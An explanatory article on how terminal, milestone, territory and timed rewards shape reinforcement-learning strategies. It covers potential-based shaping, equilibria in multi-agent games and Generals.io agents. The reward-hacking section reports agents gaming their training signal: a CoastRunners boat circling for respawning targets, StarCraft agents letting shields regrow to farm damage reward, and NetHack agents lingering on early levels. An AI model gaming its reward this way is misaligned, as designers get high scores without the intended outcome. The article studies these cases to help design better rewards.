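# Terminal and Milestone Rewards: How Reward Structure Shapes the Strategies Agents Learn

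## Terminal, milestone, territory and timed rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (in chess, the position on the board) and chooses an action. It then receives the next state and a number called the reward. A person usually writes the rule that computes this number. One complete run, such as one game, is called an episode.

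The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A strategy here means a recognisable pattern in a policy, such as attacking early or holding ground. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Because most environments involve chance, training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

Many methods also discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from a run of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is

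r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step counts for 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. With γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

### The four kinds

An agent receives a terminal reward, such as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, only when the episode ends. It receives a milestone reward when it reaches an intermediate event or subgoal, such as picking up a key or destroying a tower. An important difference among milestones is that the agent can earn some rewards only once per episode and others every time it reaches the milestone.

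A territory reward depends on the ground or positions an agent takes or holds. Rewarding capture favours taking ground, while a reward at every step favours keeping it and also favours long episodes. A timed score depends on how long the agent takes or survives. A penalty for each step and a score based on lap time both encourage the agent to finish quickly, while a bonus for each step of survival encourages it to last longer. Designers often combine several of these in one reward schedule.

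Whether a reward is sparse or dense is a separate matter. A reward is sparse if it is zero at most steps and dense if it is non-zero at most steps. A terminal reward is sparse in any long episode, but so is a schedule with two milestones in a thousand steps. Usage varies, and *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines density as the share of possible transitions whose reward exceeds a base reward, typically zero. If every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, that is the base reward, and the schedule counts as sparse under this definition even though no step gives a reward of zero.

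Reward density, the share of transitions that give a reward, is also a poor guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts took a small environment in which 3 of 101 transitions gave a reward and removed unrewarded transitions one at a time. This raised the density, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often.

### Assault or hold: a worked example

Suppose an agent faces a fortified position for up to ten steps. On each step it can hold or assault. An assault ends the episode with a win (+1) or a loss (−1). If the agent never assaults, it gets 0. There is no discounting.

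With a 60% chance of success, the assault has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Holding throughout earns 0, so the best policy is to attack. But the terminal reward does not determine when to attack, because an assault on the tenth step is worth as much as one on the first.

With an added territory reward of 0.05 for every step held, the best plan is to hold for nine steps, collecting 0.45, and assault on the tenth, for an expected total of 0.65. Holding all ten steps earns only 0.5. The agent still wins 60% of the time, but it now waits until the last step to attack.

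With a 40% chance of success, the assault is worth −0.2, so under the terminal reward alone the agent should hold. A penalty of 0.05 per step held reverses this, because holding for ten steps is now worth −0.5. Attacking immediately is then better than holding for ten steps whenever the chance of success is above 25%. A milestone can have a similar effect. If every assault, won or lost, first breaches an outer wall, and the breach earns 0.3, the 40% assault is worth +0.1 and the agent attacks.

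| Chance of success | Reward per step held | Attack at once | Hold nine, then attack | Hold all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 60% | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 40% | none | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 40% | +0.05 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 40% | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.50 |

The effect of a reward schedule also depends on the agent's odds of success. Rewarding ground held changes nothing for the agent with a 40% chance, which would hold anyway. A time penalty only determines when the agent with a 60% chance should attack. The size of the terminal reward matters too. If a loss were worth −2 instead of −1, the 60% assault would have an expected value of −0.2, and the agent would hold.

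### Best strategy, learned strategy, speed

Anyone can work out the best policy in this example by hand, but a learning agent has to find it through training. A reward schedule can change which policy is best, which policy training finds, or only how fast training finds it.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid-world experiment in which the best policy changed with the size of the goal reward. Locked doors blocked all three routes to the goal. Agents earned 2 points for each key they picked up and 2 for each door they opened. One group earned 10 points for reaching the goal, and the other earned 1,000.

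After 3,150 training episodes, all 100 separately trained agents in each group reached the goal. Agents with the small terminal reward took 24 steps and collected 12 points from keys and doors on the way, while those with the large one took about 12 steps and collected about 4.5 points.

Discounting explains most of this. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 is worth about 314 if it arrives on step 12 and about 89 on step 24, so a detour for a few keys loses far more than it gains. For a reward of 10, the same delay lowers its value by only about 2 points, and the longer route offers roughly 8 more points in keys and doors before discounting. Both groups had milestones plus a terminal reward and differed only in the ratio between them, which is a reason to be wary of general claims about what "milestone rewards" do.

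The same experiment shows that the learned policy can differ from the best policy for a long time. After 150 episodes, the two groups took nearly the same number of steps on average (24.7 and 22.5). Agents with the large terminal reward found a long route first and switched to the short one only after much more training.

A terminal reward may describe the task perfectly and still fail to train a good policy, because an agent that never succeeds never receives the reward. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise on models that solve puzzles by generating video. On mazes, where the model already succeeded 66.1% of the time, 1,000 training steps raised success to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, success rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

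The timing of rewards can matter as much as their frequency. Molinghen and Lenaerts used an environment in which agents had to block laser beams for one another to reach the exits, but received no reward for crossing a beam. The researchers added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, using potential-based shaping, a form of added reward that leaves the best policies unchanged. Agents with the added reward learned a good policy much faster. Results got steadily worse as the researchers delayed this reward by one to four steps, although rewards were just as frequent. They repeated the training with 30 different random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

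An added reward can also slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient methods, which shift probability towards actions that did better than the policy's current average. If a poor output earns more than that average but less than the best output, training can stall near the poor one. Similarly, an agent in a war game that earns a middling reward for a secure foothold might be slow to discover that it could have won, though the paper's theorem concerns simpler settings than a war game.

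Some reward schedules change only how fast an agent learns. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid world and kept the roughly 5,000 whose best policy was the one they wanted. They trained agents on each with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from every action in every state. The agents differed greatly in how quickly they came to prefer the right actions.

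Adding rewards does not always speed up learning. In a corridor of 60 states, agents learned faster with a plain schedule (−1 per step, +1 at the goal) than with one that also gave a slightly higher reward at a subgoal every three states.

Zhai and colleagues explain why milestone rewards sometimes speed up learning. Their analysis uses value iteration, which calculates how good each state is by passing value back from rewarded states, one step per round. In a small maze with the goal eight steps from the start, value needs eight rounds to reach the start if only the goal is rewarded. If one-off rewards are placed along the only route so that no leg is longer than three steps, three rounds are enough, and the agent still takes the shortest path. When there are several routes, the shortest path is no longer guaranteed, and the agent may settle for a longer one with more rewards on it.

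*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained to bring a crystal to a target orientation, either with rewards for moving in the right direction or with only −1 per step and +100 on arrival. Over five seeds, the agents without the directional rewards learned more slowly but ended up just as good.

A reward schedule that works slowly can look like one that doesn't work if training stops too early. In a small Pacman game, where the agent wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches it, Zhai and colleagues found that agents with only terminal rewards for winning or losing won 0.6% of games after 1,000 training episodes and 96.0% after 2,500. Adding a point for each food pellet raised these win rates to 78.0% and 98.4%.

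Adding a further point for every step survived hurt performance much more. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, and after 2,500 episodes it won 12.9% of its games. Its win rate was still rising, so it is unclear whether dodging was the best policy under that reward or only a stage in training.

### Games with several stable outcomes

With two or more learning agents, there may be no single best policy, because how well a policy does depends on what the other agents do. In self-play, where an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself, the opponents also change during training. Theorists therefore look for Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. A game can have several such equilibria.

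The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Hunting hare gives a smaller reward but doesn't depend on what the other hunter does. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran two learning rules on a two-stage version with identical rewards. One rule led to hare and the other to stag.

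Rewards can also affect which equilibrium agents reach. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) showed that rewarding even one of two agents for the other's payoff as well as its own makes them more likely to reach the better equilibrium. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, but this does not determine which of them training reaches.

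### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Formal treatments usually compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with a true reward, which measures what the designer cares about. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes hacking as doing well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

Stricter definitions differ on what has to go wrong. Skalse and colleagues set a low bar, calling a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this second definition.

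The assault example shows how the two senses differ. The true reward depends only on winning or losing, and the proxy adds 0.05 for each step held. At a 60% chance of success, holding for all ten steps earns more proxy reward than attacking at once (0.5 against 0.2) but less true reward, so the proxy is hackable in the first sense. Yet the best policy under the proxy only delays the attack until the last step, which loses no true reward. At a 52% chance, the best policy under the proxy never attacks, because holding for all ten steps earns 0.5 and attacking on the last earns 0.49. It therefore gives up the small positive true reward expected from an assault.

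Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. They separate agents that game the training signal from agents that break the intended limits of their environment, and allow that these categories overlap. Several of the accounts involve milestones that an agent could collect again and again:

- In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race and scored on average 20% more than human players.
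- In StarCraft II battles, agents earned reward for damage, including damage to shields that regrow. They let enemy units recover their shields and then shot them down again, instead of finishing the units off.
- In the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. If an agent can stand on a square that gives a reward of 100 at every step, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, standing there forever is worth 1,000. A goal that gives a reward of 10 once is worth at most 10, so longer training will not make the agent prefer it. Giving each milestone reward only once removes this particular incentive.

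These accounts are good evidence that agents exploit repeatable rewards. They are weaker evidence about which reward schedule to choose, because most of them lack a matched agent trained on the final result alone. That comparison would not have helped much in NetHack, because winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone gives the agent nothing to learn from.

### What would show that a strategy changed

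Showing that a reward schedule changed an agent's strategy requires measuring its behaviour, such as when it first attacks, how often it retreats or which route it takes. Win rates can stay the same even when the strategy changes. In the grid with the locked doors, both groups won 100 times out of 100, but one took twice as many steps as the other.

It also needs an evaluation score that does not depend on the training reward, because returns under two schedules are in different units. In the worked example, the patient attacker earns 0.65 and the agent with terminal reward alone earns 0.2, but they win equally often. Sowerby and colleagues avoided total reward for this reason and counted the steps on which the learner preferred the desired action. An independent score also helps to catch reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the warning sign as a training reward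 that rises while the real measure of success does not.

A comparison of reward schedules also needs several training seeds. Playing a thousand test games with one trained agent measures that agent precisely but shows little about what a second training run would have produced. In a game like the stag hunt, two runs with the same reward may settle on different equilibria, so with only one run per schedule, a difference due to luck could look like an effect of the reward. The Pacman percentages are averages over 1,000 trials, with no measure of how much separately trained agents vary. The locked-door results are more reliable because each is based on 100 training runs.

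Even good evidence of this sort may not show which of the three effects is responsible. A researcher can compute the best policy under each reward in a small grid and compare it with what the agents learned, but nobody can do this in a full-sized strategy game. A lasting difference between two sets of agents trained on such a game shows only that training found different strategies.

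## When added rewards leave the best strategy unchanged

In the worked example, a reward of 0.05 for each step held was enough to make an agent with a 52% chance of winning give up the attack. Potential-based shaping lets a designer add rewards without this side effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this method leaves the best policies unchanged.

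The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. This is a rough score of how promising the state is, for example minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the normal one:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor used to compute the agent's return. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. According to the theorem, any policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them, and vice versa.

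### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Without discounting, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁))

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Discounting doesn't spoil this. The γ in the formula for F gives Φ(s₁) a weight of +γ in the first extra reward, and discounting gives it a weight of −γ in the second. In general,

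return with shaping = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state is set before it acts. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The intermediate terms cancel within each episode, whichever states the agent visits, so the result also holds in environments that involve chance.

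The same sum works starting from any state. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, notes that shaping lowers the expected return from state s by exactly Φ(s), whatever policy the agent follows. A policy whose expected return is 0.1 below the best without shaping is therefore still 0.1 below the best with it. This is useful because training often stops at a good policy rather than the best one.

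The ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state. The agent could then choose correctly by looking one step ahead, since the best actions would earn 0 on average and all others less. A designer who knew those returns would not need to train the agent, so potentials are estimates in practice. Klassen described a test on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a reward of −1 per step. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the estimated number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* reports that potentials based on distance and on subgoals substantially reduced learning time.

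### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they at first rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

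Klassen uses a simplified version with four positions in a row and the goal after the last. Each step between positions earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward and a step back together earn (−1 + 3) + (−1) = +1. With no discounting, the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

If the designer gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns +2, but a step back earns −4. The round trip therefore loses 2, as it did before the designer added any rewards. The added rewards leave the total for any other loop unchanged too, because the agent ends at the potential it started from.

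Grześ (2017) warns in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that without the γ, the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) does not have the same guarantee when the agent discounts. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back again. The plain difference gives it +1 and then −1, but the −1 comes a step later and is discounted to −0.9, so the agent gains 0.1 per trip. The correct formula gives it 0.9 and then −1, which is also discounted to −0.9, so the two rewards cancel.

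### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that for every added reward that lacks the potential form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy to one that is worse under the original reward. Further assumptions about the environment are therefore needed to guarantee that such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

A reward that isn't potential-based may still leave the best policy unchanged in the designer's own environment. For example, the reward of 0.05 per step held isn't potential-based, but it made no difference to the agent with a 40% chance of winning, which would have held anyway. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

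Added rewards based on a potential leave the best strategy unchanged even if the designer knows little about how the environment works. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use a simpler added reward, but has to check that it doesn't change the best strategy.

### Where the episode ends

Most games end after a finite number of steps, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't shrink to zero. Its value depends on the agent's actions, because they determine where the agent finishes. Grześ illustrates the problem with a choice between two exits. One earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with potential 0, so with shaping the exits are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent prefers the exit that earns 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and nearly all agents are trained with a higher discount factor than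 that.

Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero at the state where an episode stops, so the agent loses any potential it has built up on the last step. His earlier fix, leaving out the extra reward on the last step, is not enough. The sum of extra rewards then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent can also influence.

The rule also applies when an episode ends because of a time limit, a case that is easier to overlook. The agent may be in an ordinary state when time runs out. That state's potential must be treated as zero if the episode stops there, but it can keep its usual value in episodes that continue.

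The assault-or-hold example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success and there is no discounting. The agent starts just outside a zone in front of the fortified position and takes the zone on its first step of holding. The potential is 0.5 while the agent holds the zone and 0 before that.

If the potential drops to zero at every ending, the agent gains 0.5 when it takes the zone and loses 0.5 when the episode ends. These cancel, so the assault is again worth 0.2 and holding for all ten steps is worth 0. If the programmer sets the potential to zero after an assault but forgets to do so at the timeout, an agent that stalls keeps its 0.5. That is more than the 0.2 from an assault, so the best policy never attacks.

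| Potential after an assault | Potential at timeout | Value of assault | Value of holding all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The last row of the table is also safe because both choices gain 0.5, so the assault keeps its lead of 0.2. Grześ proves that, without discounting, any constant potential is safe if it is the same at every ending. The goal in Klassen's bicycle example can have a potential of 9 because the episode can only end there. With discounting, a positive constant is worth more the sooner the episode ends, so it acts as a hidden reward for finishing early. A potential of zero at every ending is safe with or without discounting.

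### One-off milestones and the choice of route

An ordinary milestone bonus resembles a potential-based reward, except that the agent keeps the bonus when the episode ends. In an earlier variant of the assault example, every assault breached an outer wall and earned 0.3 for it, win or lose. To write this as a potential, a designer could give every state after the breach a potential of 0.3 and every state before it a potential of 0. The agent would then gain 0.3 at the breach and lose 0.3 when the episode ended.

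An ordinary bonus can change the best strategy because it is never repaid. With the bonus alone, an assault with a 40% chance of success was worth +0.1, so the agent attacked. Adding the repayment brings the assault's value back to −0.2, and the agent holds. One-off checkpoint rewards for moving the ball up a football pitch are not repaid either.

Because no later deduction offsets the milestone bonuses, they can change which strategy is best when the agent can choose between routes with different milestones. If every route to the goal passes the same milestones, the total bonus is the same for each, so without discounting it cannot favour one route over another. If a longer route has more milestones, the extra bonuses can outweigh the reward lost to delay, as they did for the agents with the small terminal reward in the locked-door grid.

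Zhai and colleagues give conditions under which an agent will go straight for the goal even when it could collect a milestone. The conditions apply when the agent can reach the goal without passing another milestone, and they depend on the discount factor, the spacing of the milestones and the ratio of the goal reward to the milestone reward. With γ = 0.9 and milestones at least five steps apart, an agent heads directly for a goal worth ten times as much as a milestone, even when the goal is three steps farther away than the nearest milestone. If the goal is worth only twice as much, the guarantee holds only when the goal is at least two steps closer than the nearest milestone. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may also take the shortest path when they aren't met.

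Agents learn faster with milestone rewards. Zhai and colleagues trained 100 Q-learning agents for each reward schedule in a maze with a single route. After 36 training episodes, all 100 agents with milestone rewards reached the goal, but only 10 of those with a terminal reward alone did. In a grid with three locked routes, all 100 agents with milestone rewards succeeded after 80 episodes, compared with 10 of those with only a terminal reward. After 160 episodes, 26 of the terminal-reward agents were still failing. Three neural-network methods also learned faster with milestones.

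In the single-route maze, this speed does not lengthen the path. The bonuses there are harmless even though they are not potential-based, which illustrates the "further assumptions" in the converse theorem.

The theory behind these results assumes an environment without chance, positive rewards, and milestones of equal size, so it may not apply directly to a strategy game. Zhai and colleagues also sketch a case with a penalty on the only route to a goal worth 10. The agent still goes to the goal if the penalty is 1, but stays away if it is 10, because the penalty comes first and discounting makes the goal worth less than 10.

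A designer can also build milestones into a potential. Klassen describes a test in which the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of how many steps it takes to reach the goal. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag, and the agent earns the last 5 at the goal. The extra rewards come to 45 in total.

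Oddly, Grześ's rule gives the agent points for failing in this example. If the agent runs out of time with two flags, its potential is −25, and setting that to zero gives it 25 points. With the 20 it has earned from flags, its extra rewards total 45, as they do in every episode. The agent can therefore improve its return only through the original reward of −1 per step.

### Several players

Potential-based shaping also leaves Nash equilibria unchanged when there is more than one learning agent. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove this by fixing the policies of all players but one. That player then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so its best replies stay the same. Because this is true of each player, the equilibria also stay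 the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* extends the result to players with different potentials.

Added rewards may still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents choose an action, and they earn 10 if the actions match and −10 if they differ. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky branch and matching. Taking the risky branch and failing to match is not, because the first agent could earn more by switching to the safe branch.

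The researchers repeated each training run 100 times. Without shaping, the agents reached the best outcome, matching on the risky branch, in 72% of runs. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, while one that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero, and the agents settled on the safe branch instead. Neither potential changed the set of equilibria.

The misleading potential still did not make the agents mismatch, because mismatching was not an equilibrium. The agents did learn to mismatch when the researchers used ordinary bonuses, giving 30 for entering the mismatch state and smaller amounts on the way there. The bonus of 30 turned the loss of 10 for mismatching into a gain of 20, which was more than the 10 for matching.

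The condition on endings also applies to games with several players. Grześ considers the same game, but with episodes that stop as soon as the agents collect their payoff. If the mismatch state still has a large enough potential when the episode ends, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium. With the payoffs above, that potential would have to exceed 20 if all other potentials are zero. The misleading potential in Devlin and Kudenko's experiment was only 15, too small to make mismatching an equilibrium even if it were never subtracted from the agents' rewards.

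### Shaping as a head start

If shaping doesn't change the best strategy, it must work by changing how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for Q-learning with a table of estimated returns (Q-values), potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that learns without these added rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s.

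Given the same experiences, both learners adjust their estimates by the same amount at every step. Their estimates for a state always differ by Φ(s) for every action. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between a state's estimates, so both learners choose each action with the same probability. Shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with estimates of how good each state is. Experience can correct wrong estimates, but this takes time.

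Learning the best strategy may take a long time. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as fast as possible. If the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates in an environment without randomness, it grows only polynomially. A poorly chosen potential can have the same effect as initial estimates that are too low.

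How much a potential helps also depends on the learning method. Grześ discusses R-max, which builds a model of its environment and assumes that unfamiliar states are as good as possible, so that the agent explores them. Only the potentials of unfamiliar states can affect where this agent explores, however informative the potentials of familiar states are. Wiewiora's equivalence result covers tables of estimates, and he leaves a careful analysis of continuous state spaces to later work.

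For a single agent, wrong initial estimates delay learning the best strategy but don't prevent it, provided that training continues long enough and the agent keeps exploring. With several agents, the effect can be permanent. Devlin and Kudenko explain that shaping changes which actions an agent tries early on, which changes what all the others experience and learn. By the time experience has corrected the first agent's estimates, the group may have settled on a different equilibrium from the one it would have reached without shaping.

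The theorem is about the best policies, and a training run may stop long before it finds one. Suppose two agents train for the same length of time against the same fixed opponent, one with a correctly built potential and one without, and then play differently. The potential cannot have changed which strategy is best. Either at least one agent has not finished learning, or the two have found different strategies that are equally good. In self-play, they may also have reached different equilibria. The same reasoning applies to a potential based on land and army size in a war game, even if the agent trained with it seizes ground much sooner.

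## Land against victory: Generals.io and Lux AI

In the online war game Generals.io, each player starts with a single cell, the general, on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells. Land is useful, but a player wins by capturing the other player's general. A group at Charles University in Prague trained one strong agent with extra rewards based on land, armies and castles, and later a much stronger one on wins and losses alone.

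On each turn, a player moves units from one cell to a neighbouring cell, or passes. Moving onto an empty cell claims it. When two armies meet, their units cancel one for one and the larger army keeps the difference. A player's general and castles each produce one unit every second turn, and each ordinary cell the player owns gains one unit every 50 turns. Neutral castles start with 40 to 50 units, which an attacker has to outnumber. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows both players' total land and army.

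Players therefore have to choose between building and attacking. A castle that takes 45 units to acquire needs 90 turns to replace them, and its owner has a smaller army until then. An opponent who attacks in that time may win.

### A potential made of land, armies and castles

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained a neural network to imitate human moves from 16,320 games, each with at least one highly rated player. They then improved it through self-play. The agent earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus potential-based rewards, which leave the best strategy unchanged. The potential was

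Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each of the three terms compares the agent's count x with the opponent's count x′:

log(x / x′) / log(R)

The logarithm makes the comparison symmetric, so having twice the opponent's land scores as far above zero as having half of it scores below. R is a constant that keeps each term between −1 and 1. The paper gives no value for it, so the following example assumes R = 2.

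Suppose the agent has 60 cells to the opponent's 50 and 150 units to the opponent's 120, and each side has one castle. The potential is 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0, or about 0.18. The agent then uses 45 units to capture a second castle. It now has 61 cells and two castles, but its army has shrunk to 105 units, fewer than the opponent's 120. The potential rises to about 0.43, so the agent earns 0.25 immediately, although the castle will take 90 turns to replace the units used to capture it.

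Straka (2026) explains in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that the agent loses this 0.25 reward by the end of the game, because the potential is then zero. The opponent's potential is always the negative of the agent's, so whatever one player gains from shaping, the other loses.

### All-out attack or material advantage

Straka and Schmid observed that self-play without shaping quickly produced an aggressive agent that spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players who defended well could beat it. With shaping, the agent concentrated on building a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. It won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped agent.

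This result shows that the unshaped agent had not found the best strategy. Generals.io is symmetric, so an equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting draws as half a win. An agent that loses almost 72% of its games to another agent cannot be playing an equilibrium strategy. The shaping rewards didn't change which strategy was best, so they must have changed which strategy training found.

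The paper also reports that the unshaped agent won 68.8% of its games against the agent trained only to imitate humans, and the shaped agent won 73.6%. That difference is surprisingly small. Given the results of the other two matchups, the Elo rating system, which predicts results from differences in playing strength, would put the shaped agent's expected score against the imitator at about 85%. The shaped agent seems to have been particularly good at beating all-out attackers, which is indirect evidence that the two agents had different styles.

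The direct evidence is only descriptive, since Straka and Schmid give no figures for how often each agent attacked, when it first attacked or how many castles it captured. The 2,000 games also compare only one trained agent of each kind.

Straka's walkthrough makes it less likely that the result was an accident of one run. Self-play without shaping "always converged to a single style", and every shaped variant comfortably beat the unshaped agent. The shaped agents expanded more effectively and sometimes captured a castle, which the unshaped, attacking agent never did. Changing the weights on land, army and castles also produced visibly different players, although the shaping theorem covers all of these potentials. One expanded harder, another hoarded its army and another prioritized castles. These descriptions, too, are impressions from watching games.

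### A stronger agent with no reward for land

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new agent that earned +1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing else. They entered it on the game's public ladder for two months, and it came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. By late September 2026, it had 189 wins and 67 losses against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and 32 wins and 18 losses against shimatetsu, the other top human. It also beat the 2025 agent 22–1, and its one loss came when its connection failed.

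An agent can therefore reach expert play without a reward for territory in a game where territory produces armies. Given enough experience, it can learn the value of land from how land affects winning.

It would be a mistake to read the 22–1 score as a comparison of reward schedules, because almost everything else about the agents differed too:

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | win or loss, plus potential | win or loss |
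| Starting point | imitation of human games | random |
| Network | convolutional | transformer |
| Training opponents | pool of three earlier versions | current version of itself |
| Reinforcement learning | 36 hours on one GPU | 7 days on four GPUs |

The two agents differed even more in experience than in computing time, because the group had written a far faster simulator. Straka's walkthrough gives about 143 million samples for the 2025 agent, while the settings reported by Straka and colleagues imply roughly 40 billion turns of play for its successor.

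It is also unclear how the 2026 agent's style compares with that of the unshaped agent from 2025. One clue is that its self-play games averaged about 730 turns, while the 10,000 human games that the researchers replayed to check their simulator averaged about 390. An agent that relied entirely on an early attack would be unlikely to play such long games. However, more than a third of the human games ended in a resignation, and the agent never resigns, so some of the extra turns come from games that were already decided.

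### Starting closer to the enemy

The 2026 agent did get another kind of help, because Straka and colleagues found that training directly on full-sized games was not effective. The generals in these games start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general, so the agent won too rarely to learn from its wins.

They therefore began with the generals only 2–6 steps apart. Once the agent won at least 60% of games against an opponent making random moves, they increased the distance to 4–8 steps, then to 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28. A training plan that moves from easier to harder versions of a task is called a curriculum.

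This curriculum served part of the purpose of milestone rewards by bringing the goal closer, rather than by rewarding progress towards a distant one. The agent first learns to capture a nearby general and can then build on that skill when the general is farther away.

Unlike a milestone bonus, the curriculum leaves no extra incentive in the last stage, when the agent plays the full game and only the result counts. But the curriculum could still influence which strategy the agent learns. For example, when the generals are four steps apart, there is little time to build anything, so these games could teach the agent to attack early. The paper doesn't test for this. "Trained on win or loss alone" accurately describes the agent's reward, but the researchers also chose the order in which it played easy and hard games.

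### A controlled comparison

Straka and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained four agents with shaping and four without, using the same network and curriculum, on smaller boards of 18 × 18 cells. Each shaped agent had an unshaped counterpart with the same random seed.

After 24 hours of training on one GPU each, the shaped agents were about 150 Elo points ahead on average and won 75% of direct games. After 48 hours, their average lead had fallen to about 90 points and their win rate to 65%. They had also been behind on average for roughly the first 1,500 of 10,000 training iterations.

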